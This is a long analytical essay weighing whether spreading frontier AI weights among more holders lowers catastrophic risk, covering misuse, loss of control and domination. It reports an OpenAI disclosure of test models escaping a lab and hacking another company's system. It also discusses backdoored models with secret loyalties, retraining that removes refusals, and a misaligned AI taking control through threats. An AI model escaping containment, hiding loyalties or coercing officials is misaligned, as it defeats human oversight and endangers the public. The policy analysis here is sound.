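# Does spreading frontier AI weights among more holders reduce the risk of catastrophe?

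## What it means to hold frontier weights, and what is in dispute

The AI model behind a service such as ChatGPT or Claude is, for most purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text and other data. Once training ends, the weights can be saved as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or consent. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model has open weights if its developer posts the file for anyone to download.

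Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether the world is safer when few or many hold frontier weights. The pluralist case for wide distribution is that many independent holders would check one another, strengthen defense, and keep the failure of any single company or government from harming everyone. The restrictive case is that each new holder adds another chance of disaster, and that some attacks take far fewer resources than any defense against them. Both sides are concerned with catastrophe, meaning mass death, lasting collapse of vital systems, or an irreversible seizure of power.

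### Holders and users

Most people who use a frontier model never hold its weights. They send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API), and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns the answers. This hosted access lets the provider read inputs and outputs, block requests, fix a fault for every user at once, and close accounts. However, the provider can also lose the ability to serve anyone. In the summer of 2026, the US government imposed export controls after a dispute over a security vulnerability, which forced Fable and Mythos, two models from the US developer Anthropic, offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A party with its own copy of the weights on its own machines could have kept using the models, whether or not the law allowed it.

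Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it with nobody watching. A holder can also train the model on new examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behavior. This retraining can remove safeguards. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as the knowledge of chemistry, so a holder with some skill can train away the refusals and keep the chemistry. The separate filters that a provider runs around its model do not come with the file. The developer cannot fix these problems later, because nobody can fully retrieve, monitor or patch a model across all its copies, as Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out.

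Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla (the organization behind the Firefox browser, and a campaigner for open models), doubts that a provider's ability to cut off users does much for safety. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, observed that the power to revoke access comes from the API contract, so it applies only to a lab's own customers. In his view, the people the safety argument is about "were never customers". He is right about the contracts, but his conclusion is much stronger for capabilities that open models already have than for those they still lack. While the best model is available only through its provider's service, an attacker who wants it has to steal it or become a customer, whose account the provider can close. Once an equally capable model can be downloaded from the internet, the power to close accounts does very little.

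A party can come to hold frontier weights in several ways. It can train a model itself, which takes more chips, data and skilled people than most companies or states can gather. Distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, reduces the resources needed. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, though not past it. A developer can also provide a copy under contract, for instance to a cloud company that runs the model in its own data centers. A state can obtain a model from a company under its authority; Amodei worries about one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services. Thieves can copy the weights, which are stored as a file. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone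 can download them.

These ways of acquiring a model differ in who can become a holder. Under a contract, the developer chooses the holder and can require inspections and impose penalties. Training favors those with money and skill, theft favors skilled intruders, and anyone with an internet connection can download published weights. Licenses only partly limit who uses those weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of Kimi K3 under a custom license on July 27, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, a business that sells access to language models and has annual revenue above $20 million must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That requirement matters to a firm with lawyers and assets, but a criminal group can ignore it. Going from three holders to ten by contract is therefore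 very different from going from three to an unknown number by publication, and an argument for adding holders by contract does not necessarily support publishing the weights.

People in this debate often confuse holders with users. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosted models, is a popular source of figures on how far open models have spread. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of its ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights. But each of those requests went to a server run by some company, so the figure measures use, and one holder can serve a million users. Airbnb uses Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. It told Reuters that its Chinese models run only through approved US-based providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.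 On that description, Airbnb is a user, and its providers are the holders, with the usual power to monitor it and cut it off. Unlike the customer of a closed model, though, Airbnb can switch to another company that has the same weights, or download them and become a holder itself.

### Downloadable and usable

Kimi K3 also shows that someone who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (in effect, weights), and the file is roughly 1.4 terabytes even in a compressed format that uses about half a byte for each, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. K3 has a mixture-of-experts design, meaning that each step of its work activates only part of the network, here 104 billion parameters. This saves a lot of calculation but much less memory, because the next step may need a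 different part, and to run at a reasonable speed the machine has to keep the whole file in memory it can read quickly. An Nvidia H100, a common AI accelerator (a chip built for such work), has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eighteen of them would just about hold K3's weights, with almost no memory left for the computation itself.

A hobbyist cannot do this at home, but a company can, and so can a well-funded criminal group that rents the machines. Renting gives the cloud company some control, because it can switch off its servers even though it cannot recall the weights. Truthout stresses how concentrated the hardware and cloud markets remain, with Nvidia leading in accelerators and Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing.

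Smaller models are much easier to hold but less capable. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmark tests into one score, Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip twenty-three points below. Far fewer parties can therefore run models near the frontier. This barrier weakens over time, however. Mozilla estimates that the list price of running a model of GPT-4's class (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023) fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Price doesn't directly measure hardware requirements, but the drop suggests how quickly smaller holders become able to run models of a given capability.

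### Three routes to catastrophe

"Safer" is ambiguous in this dispute because a frontier model could contribute to catastrophe in at least three ways, and the number of holders affects each differently.

Misuse is the most familiar risk. Someone who wants to cause harm on a vast scale could use a model to design a pathogen, for example, or disable a power grid. Having more holders raises the chance that one of them is such a person, but it also gives more people the tools to stop an attack. Much of the disagreement is about which effect is larger.

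Loss of control and accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, gained access to the open internet and hacked another company's internal system. OpenAI was well funded and kept the weights of its leading models to itself, so having few holders does not eliminate the risk. But each additional holder who runs and modifies a powerful model creates another opportunity for a similar incident, perhaps with fewer staff to notice it.

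For the risk of domination, by contrast, having too few holders is itself the problem, since one actor could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. The pluralist case for spreading weights is most intuitive here. But many copies of a weaker model may not do much to counterbalance a stronger one. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei names permanent military superiority or deep repression by an authoritarian state as his primary concern. He considers it "irrelevant" to that concern whether the state's models have open weights, since the government may never release the most dangerous one.

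Publishing near-frontier weights might therefore make domination a little less likely and misuse much more likely. Whether that is an improvement depends on the sizes of the two effects.

The effect of spreading weights on misuse risk depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much defense it takes to cancel a given amount of attack. In a village of wooden barns where one arsonist keeps ten firefighters busy, newcomers make the village safer if they bring more than ten willing firefighters for every arsonist. If they bring only five, each wave of arrivals makes the village more dangerous, even though five in six newcomers mean well. Speed also matters, because extra firefighters can't save a barn that burns down in twenty minutes if the brigade needs forty to arrive. Offense dominance is the condition in which attack continues to take fewer resources or less time than the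 defense against it. Few people dispute that most holders would have good intentions, but that is not enough to establish the pluralist case.

### The frontier in late 2026

The strongest models are closed, and open ones lag by about four months on average, according to Mozilla. It reports that on September 1, 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States offer their leading models only through hosted services. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China publish weights, as does Mistral in France. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware, and Moonshot had not publicly responded at the time of the release, according to Digital Trends.

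General rankings are a rough guide to danger. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, but that an independent British test found its cyber capabilities far behind those of frontier models. An open model may trail by weeks in one skill and by much longer in another, and the risk of catastrophe depends on the dangerous skills. Several holders in two rival countries already have frontier weights, so the practical choice is between a handful of holders and an open-ended number.

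### The two letters of July 2026

K3's debut in mid-July turned this into a public quarrel. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the debut rattled Silicon Valley and set off an industry campaign in defense of open weights. On July 24, a group of companies published an open letter asking Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The launch copy, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Mozilla. The updated copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of August 3, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

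Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and American leadership. On safety, the signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders facing AI-equipped attackers need models of comparable capability, that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine, and that reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already made a security case for open models in a 2024 essay.) These arguments again mix reasons to use a model with reasons to hold its weights. Defenders need capable models, but a hosted service could supply many of them. Examining a model from the inside, or keeping it when a provider fails, requires a copy of the weights.

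Amodei replied to this letter in a statement for Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed with much of what the signatories had written about competition and customer control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology. He proposed mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and wanted to use the results to settle the question. This is reasonable, but a test before release mainly shows what a model can do for an attacker. How quickly hospitals or software companies would use the same model for defense depends on those institutions and is much harder to measure in advance.

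Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells hosted access to its models, and open models broaden demand for Nvidia's chips. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, though we can't tell from it which ones are false.

The other letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on July 28. In it, employees of frontier AI companies warned that automating AI research could produce capabilities that no one could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research deliberately. The letter's site showed 1,171 signatories on July 29, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 on August 2. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

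OpenAI, Google and Meta signed one letter as companies and senior members of their staff signed the other, which suggests that the letters are not opposites. The employees' statement does not mention open weights, but it is indirectly relevant to the number of holders. An agreement to slow down needs identifiable parties who can keep it, and it probably becomes harder to reach and verify as more parties acquire near-frontier models that they can improve on their own.

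By late November the US government had not restricted open weights. A White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for them, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The administration was considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Either measure would change who uses those models in the United States, but anyone who holds a copy would keep it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged the shape of their AI policy unclear. On the testing that Amodei had proposed, The Straits Times also reported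 that the administration had told leading developers over the summer that its voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models.

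## The case that many holders make the world safer

The idea that spreading AI widely could protect people from it is at least as old as OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several AI researchers founded in December 2015. Their announcement, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". According to an account of the dinner conversation behind this aim, reproduced in Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), the founders thought many independent systems would be safer than a few controlled by big corporations. They expected the independent systems to work together against a bad one, much as people cooperate to stop criminals. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".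 In the same interview, according to Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman said he wanted to avoid "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI on his blog, replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He argued that if AI improves slowly and its makers can control it, the main danger is that somebody will exploit being the only one to have it, and sharing it removes that danger. But if AI improves very quickly or is hard to control, sharing lets the most careless developer set the pace, because when a careful team stops to work on safety, somebody else may use its published research to finish first. The founders' argument therefore depended on facts about AI that nobody yet knew.

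Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, raised the same worry a few weeks later in an email to Musk, which OpenAI published in 2024. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as powerful AI came closer. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, which didn't require sharing the science. Musk agreed. The founders had not clearly distinguished between letting many people use AI and letting many people hold it, and OpenAI now gives the public access to its leading models without releasing their weights.

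Mark Zuckerberg made the case at much greater length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026. He argues that safety depends more on a balance of power than on any technical method of making AI benevolent. In his view, people's values conflict, so a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have to favor some people over others, however good its makers' intentions. In the interview behind Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

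The pluralist case has three arguments. It helps to state their premises separately because any one argument could be wrong while the others are right, and because they support different policies.

### Rivals restrain one another

1. A party whose AI is far stronger than everyone else's can overpower the courts, competitors, voters and armies that would otherwise restrain it.
2. Parties with conflicting interests and comparable AI will resist each other's attempts to dominate.
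3. Spreading frontier weights gives more parties comparable AI.
4. Therefore, spreading frontier weights makes domination less likely.

Meta's essay gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, Zuckerberg writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when he was wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when the two sides of a case often have very different skills and resources. Similarly, he writes that a company that alone had superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but the economy would be more dynamic if everyone had it.

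Litigation is a favorable example for this argument because a trial has a judge, rules that bind both sides, and a verdict the loser must accept. Under those conditions, giving both sides equal skill probably does help the better case win. Two hostile states have no such judge, and neither do a hospital and the gang attacking its computers. The example also compares only a single owner with access for everyone, and the world is already somewhere in between. Much of the protection against a single dominant power may come from the second and third strong holders, so adding a ten-thousandth would need further justification.

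Zuckerberg extends the argument to AI systems that might escape human control. He wants many agents to pursue different people's goals, so that they compete with and check each other. He also wants several frontier labs whose models have different values. He expects wide adoption to show that the agents are trustworthy, because people won't give an agent sensitive tasks unless it serves their interests. By the time billions of people rely on such agents, he reasons, developers will have solved how to align them with individuals.

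This last step needs much more support. People rely on many products with defects they can't see, and an agent that serves its owner perfectly would help an owner who wants to harm someone. Zuckerberg says that Meta's approach to alignment leaves room for "important legal and safety boundaries", but Meta can enforce these only on agents it runs itself.

### Many defenders find and fix more than a few

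1. Society depends on far more software, equipment and institutions than a few expert teams can examine.
2. The people who run these systems would find and repair many more weaknesses if they had capable AI.
3. Those repairs would prevent more harm than attackers with the same AI could add.
4. Therefore, giving capable AI to everyone reduces the harm from attacks.

Zuckerberg gives the example of a person who alone has a cybersecurity superintelligence and can break into almost any technical system. If everyone had one, he argues, people would use it to harden and update all systems, making them more secure than they are now. He is especially concerned with the "long tail" of small systems that no elite security team will ever look at. He cites the record of widely used open-source software and Hugging Face's recent use of open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident.

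The first two premises are easy to accept. A town's water utility may have one technician who looks after its computers, and a capable model would help them a great deal. The third premise is much harder to establish. The technician has to find a weakness, write or obtain a repair, and install it without interrupting the water supply, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness. Zuckerberg is most confident about the long run, saying the claim will be "definitively true" once superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure, which roughly means people can prove it has no flaw of a given kind.

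For the near term, Meta's essay proposes that frontier developers give the government early versions of new models and commit substantial technical resources to helping it harden critical infrastructure. These proposals make sense only if, for a time, general availability would not protect critical systems quickly enough by itself. The essay answers the worry about biology differently, relying heavily on controlling physical materials.

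### No single failure or capture brings everything down

1. Any company or government can make a serious mistake, fall under the control of people with bad aims, or cut others off.
2. If everyone depends on that one company or government, the damage reaches everyone.
3. Independent holders seldom fail in the same way at the same time.
4. Therefore, spreading frontier weights among independent holders limits the damage from any one failure.

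Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, objects in *d/acc* (2025) to pursuing safety through centralized control because "the center is often itself the source of risk". For example, he notes that research funded by several major governments may have started the Covid pandemic (its origin remains disputed). He also blames the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne on centralized authority over what counts as true. If several independent bodies had had equal authority, one of them might have corrected the mistake sooner.

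In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, with resilience, which tries to make society better able to absorb attacks and accidents. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce as the cost of building a given capability falls, and that it leaves the technology in a few companies' hands and makes society brittle. If protection against misuse depends on restricting access to a few models and controlling their behavior, one failure can defeat it. They would put most defenses closer to the harm. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but mail filters and browser warnings can still catch the fraud.

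Narayanan and Kapoor include competition and open models among the policies that promote resilience. But their best examples of defense don't require anyone to publish frontier weights. A mail filter, for example, works just as well against a malicious email written by a closed model. Their view also relies on a forecast that AI will change society over decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. Slow adoption leaves time to build defenses against dangerous capabilities, but defenders could also be slow to adopt AI. If attackers adopt a new model in a week and hospitals take three years, average adoption across the economy is a poor measure of the risk.

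The third premise also requires more than a large number of holders. A thousand companies that download the same file from Moonshot no longer depend on Moonshot's servers, but all thousand copies have any flaw that was in the file. The companies are independent only of the decisions Moonshot makes after release.

### What wider holding would do about AI-enabled coups

Pluralists most fear that whoever controls the best models will use them to seize power. Coups have been difficult partly because they need so many people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways that relying on people to enforce its rule restrains a government. It can't mistreat its security forces too badly, or the part of the population they come from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Its police and soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces weaken both restraints.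 Protest also becomes a weaker check if a state can use AI to predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on officials.

Company insiders, like state leaders, could exploit this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI they use internally, describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next-generation model. With no effective oversight, they begin using it to consolidate power for themselves. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might reveal the plot, but here AI systems would do most of the conspirators' work.

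*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three main risk factors for a coup. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI with extraordinary abilities in hacking, weapons development, strategy or persuasion. Spreading weights among more holders would affect these three factors very differently.

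Spreading weights would help most against plotters who have exclusive access to powerful models. If a rival company, a legislature and several allied governments have models as good as the plotters', they have a better chance of noticing the plot and defending against it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities with multiple independent parties. But the rivals need a comparable model when the attempt happens, and in the scenario from *AI Behind Closed Doors* the public has never seen the executive's model. Publishing last year's weights would do little about that, and nobody outside the company can publish weights that the company keeps to itself. Other companies at the frontier would help, as would outside inspection of how a developer uses its models internally, and neither requires weights that anyone can download.

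In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg describes labs that train powerful models and keep them for themselves as the most dangerous scenario, however responsible their reasons sound. His remedy is for labs to release what they build. For Meta, he proposes that an independent board approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. He acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, which makes it reasonable to ask how independent the board could be in a serious dispute with him. Even an independent board would review only releases, so it would not stop the executive in the coup scenario, who never releases anything.

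Spreading the weights more widely does much less to protect against an automated army loyal to one person. If a president has ten thousand armed drones that obey only him, a university with the same AI model still has no drones. Before the army exists, the university's model might help journalists expose the plan or help lawyers challenge the purchase in court, which could matter a lot. Once the drones are in service, the outcome depends mainly on whose commands they accept. A legislature could require automated forces to refuse unlawful orders, or split the authority to command them, however many parties hold the model's weights.

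Spreading weights more widely offers partial protection against secret loyalties in AI models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over an AI-controlled military, including backdoors, instructions from insiders and cyberattack. Outsiders who hold the weights can test and inspect a model without asking its developer, which raises the chance that somebody finds a backdoor. They could still miss one, because a hidden trigger can be very hard to find even with the full weights, and the military may run a modified version that no outsider has seen. Buying models from several independent developers would also help, since a plotter would have to corrupt more than one of them.

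Spreading weights could make some coups easier. A general in a small country could get help planning one from a downloaded model with its refusals removed, and no provider would be able to report him. Wider access to weights may therefore make it harder for one actor to dominate the world while giving more people a chance to seize a single country. Pluralists tend to discuss the first effect, but the second may matter more to people in countries with weak institutions.

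*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a leading company or country could also dominate economically. It could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming unexploited sources of power, filing patents on an unprecedented scale, or shaping regulation while it has influence. The paper considers a case where one group starts with an economic lead over another because it is further along the same growth curve.

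The shape of the curve matters a great deal. Under ordinary exponential growth, a one-year lead keeps A ahead by a constant ratio. If both groups grow at 10 percent a year, A always has 1.1 times B's output. Suppose instead that growth itself accelerates, so that B's output at time *t* is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is a date at which the formula would become infinite (real growth would have to slow before then). A is one year ahead, so A's output is 1/(*T* − *t* − 1). The ratio of A's output to B's is:

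(*T* − *t*) / (*T* − *t* − 1)

Eleven years before *T*, A has 1.1 times B's output, the same ratio as in the exponential case. A has 1.5 times as much three years before *T* and twice as much two years before. The gap widens even if neither group attacks the other.

Sharing frontier weights would help B to the extent that B is behind because it lacks the technology. It would help much less if B lacks chips, power stations and factories, since those determine how much work the shared model can do.

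### From wide access to wide holding

Much of Zuckerberg's argument supports giving everyone access to powerful AI, but doesn't by itself show that everyone should hold the weights. The main product he describes is a personal agent that Meta would offer to billions of people, with a free version and an auction for more computing power. Those people would use the model without holding its weights. The superintelligent lawyers he describes could make litigation fairer even if they all ran on Meta's servers.

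Access to a model through its provider isn't enough when the provider, or someone with power over the provider, is the party that needs checking. If someone wants to sue Meta, an AI lawyer that Meta runs, and can modify or switch off, is a poor check on Meta. The same applies to a government that can order the provider to cut people off. Access through a rival provider may be enough. Someone with a copy of the weights has stronger protection, provided that the copy is good enough and the holder can afford to run it.

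Courts, legislatures, universities and allied governments might each need a model that no one else can withdraw. This is a real but limited argument for more holders, because a developer could guarantee that access by contract without publishing the weights. Publishing them is easier to justify when the people who need protection are numerous, poor or unknown in advance, such as dissidents under a government that controls every local provider. A developer can't sign contracts with all of them, and some would be in danger if it did.

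Zuckerberg proposes both giving people access to hosted models and publishing some weights. According to Axios, Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and planned to do the same for a version of its foundational model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. In the essay, he also promises a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user tells an agent. This mode would give users one of the main benefits of holding the weights, but it would weaken monitoring about as much as releasing them would. Meta could still update the model or close an account, but it would lose much of its ability to notice that someone was planning an attack.

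### How equal should the balance be?

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg argues for a "balance of power" in which society must ensure that the defenders who keep bad actors in check always have more power and resources. He says that law enforcement and the military already have more weapons and better intelligence-gathering than criminals, and that with AI they will also have more computing power. He expects this to let them get much more intelligence from the same models, and says that in some cases they will have better models.

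Zuckerberg also wants leading labs to give the government intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before training ends. Officials could then start securing critical systems before the public has the finished model. If a lab hands over the checkpoint as a file, the government would hold frontier weights before anyone else outside the lab. Zuckerberg prefers this to mandatory waiting periods because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead.

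This is a sensible reply to the worry that criminals will have the same model as the police, but it is in tension with the argument that rivals with comparable AI restrain one another. If an army with the same weights and ten thousand times the chips can overpower criminals, it can probably overpower citizens too. Zuckerberg also warns of government tyranny and wants the overall balance to favor individuals. Both aims are compatible if the state is stronger than any gang and weaker than the public as a whole. Democracies roughly work this way now, partly because police and soldiers are members of the public and can refuse to act against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that automation weakens this restraint. The government's extra computing power would therefore need strong legal and political controls, which a widely available personal agent doesn't supply.

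Buterin is much more suspicious of armed states than Zuckerberg is. He thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence leads to disaster, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety rules they pass. He is also more worried about spreading powerful technology before defenses exist. In an essay in late 2023, he first set out a philosophy he calls d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, rather than technology in general.

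He rejects decentralization without defense. He argues that a world that favors attackers faces a constant risk of catastrophe, and a risk that somebody will present himself as the protector and stay in charge permanently. If he is right, spreading dangerous capabilities too early could produce the domination that pluralists want to prevent, because frightened people may accept a ruler who promises to stop the attacks.

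Buterin illustrates what the defenses might look like with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Buildings already have good air filtering, and instructions for making a vaccine in ordinary medical facilities will be available within weeks. About 60 percent of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. That is enough for each case to cause fewer than one new infection on average, and the outbreak disappears within two months. The defenses are widely distributed, and no central authority has to run them. Very few of them require the public to have frontier AI weights, and filters and ventilation don't require AI at all. People could therefore adopt much of d/acc without changing the number of frontier holders.

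The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect superintelligence within a few years. They argue that there isn't enough time to build all these defenses, so governments also have to slow down dangerous AI. He first proposes legal liability, with much of it falling on users and some on the companies that deploy or develop models, since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests holding equipment owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. A data center's owner would then have a strong reason to secure it, no matter who held the model that attacked it.

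If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. One version would put a special chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, and the hardware would stop working unless it received weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies. The bodies couldn't authorize one machine without authorizing all the others, so no government could quietly exempt its army. The system wouldn't cover consumer computers. Buterin considers this a temporary measure, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. Until then, anyone could keep a copy of the weights, but any one of the three bodies could stop nearly everyone from running a frontier model at scale.

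## The case for keeping the number of holders small

The restrictive case begins with the possibility, which Buterin also takes seriously, that technology will one day let a handful of people do enormous damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilization that discovers it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

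Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industrial effort to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Almost everyone would have been horrified by the idea of doing this, but cities would probably have been destroyed anyway, because any large population includes a few people who would do it.

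His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

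If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, 830 people in a world of 8.3 billion would use it. Everyone else's good intentions help only if there is also a defense that works.

A frontier model could add to the risk of catastrophe without itself being what Bostrom calls a black ball. Many people who would like to kill on a vast scale lack the skill, and recruiting skilled colleagues is risky because they might refuse or talk. A downloadable model that supplied most of the missing skill would remove that obstacle for everyone at once. Whether any model can do this is an empirical question that Bostrom doesn't settle. He argues about what would follow if such a technology existed without an adequate defense.

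Bostrom thinks that stabilizing a vulnerable world in general would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the strength of this reason for surveillance depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, and he also discusses the dangers of surveillance. Keeping the number of holders small looks mild by comparison. If five companies hold the weights that make a weapon easy to build, the authorities have to watch those five companies, but if anyone can download the weights, they may have to watch everyone who buys laboratory equipment. Pluralists who care about liberty should take this advantage seriously, although it shrinks as training gets cheaper and more parties can build an equivalent model themselves.

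### Each project is another draw

A related argument compares training a highly capable model to drawing from an urn of AI systems. Some of the systems would do what their makers intend, and others would pursue aims of their own. Each independent project draws once, and its developers can't be certain which kind they have. If one bad system is enough for catastrophe, every extra project adds risk, even if all the developers are equally careful. Competition adds to the risk by giving developers a reason to skip safety work, but the argument doesn't depend on competition.

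The case for few holders depends on a bad system doing more harm than a good one can prevent. Suppose one company builds a trustworthy AI, and three months later another builds an AI that wants to seize control. The head start helps only if the first AI can stop the second, or prepare the world for it, in those three months. That may not be enough time, since killing people is easy and can't be undone. An AI could also take control without killing everyone if it could make credible threats against a small number of officials and their families. These intuitions are plausible, but no such conflict has ever happened, so they don't justify much confidence.

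Pluralists can reply that one careful developer may help everyone. It might find a reliable way to align powerful AI and share it, or show by experiment that ordinary training methods produce systems that seek power. If two of five projects succeed, the world could be better off than with a single project that has a 40 percent chance of success, because the single project may fail with nobody else able to help.

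The usual answer is that companies don't readily give valuable secrets to competitors, and that a warning achieves little unless someone acts on it. If a government uses the warning to stop the other developers, much of the safety comes from central control. This is fair, but a rule that binds five developers is very different from having only one. All five could need permission for a dangerous training run and still watch one another. The argument from draws therefore supports controlling which risky projects go ahead much more strongly than it supports a monopoly.

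The harm a misaligned system could do also changes over time. More attempts at solving alignment are probably worth the extra accidents while that harm is limited, but probably not once a single system could design a weapon that kills most people.

Every copy of a downloaded model starts as the same system, so a download isn't quite a draw in the same sense. But each holder can then change its copy and use it in its own way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a single individual could unleash a dangerous AI. If that is true, the other holders' caution is useful only insofar as it helps contain the careless one.

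More projects also give thieves more opportunities. Suppose a spy agency has an even chance of stealing the weights of a single central project. Against three companies, it has to divide its effort, and its chance against each falls to one in three. If the attempts are independent, it still gets at least one model about 70 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show why the average company's security can be a misleading measure, because the thief needs only one company to be careless.

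### Why defenders can lose with better odds

Even if well-meaning people hold most of the AI, they could still lose to attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers on critical infrastructure have the advantage, partly because one overlooked flaw can be enough and because operators are slow to install fixes.

Suppose a friendly researcher's AI finds a flaw in a pump controller used by 4,000 water utilities, and the manufacturer writes a fix that afternoon. Each utility still has to test the fix, find a time when it can safely stop the pumps, and perhaps send a technician to a remote site. If 99 percent of them do this within a week, forty will still be vulnerable. The fix may even help an attacker, who can study what it changes to find the flaw.

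Giving the same AI to another million well-meaning people does almost nothing to help those forty utilities, because those people can't lawfully break into a utility's network to install the fix, however competent they are. The utility has to stay within its budget, follow safety rules and keep supplying water to its customers, while an attacker can ignore all of these constraints.

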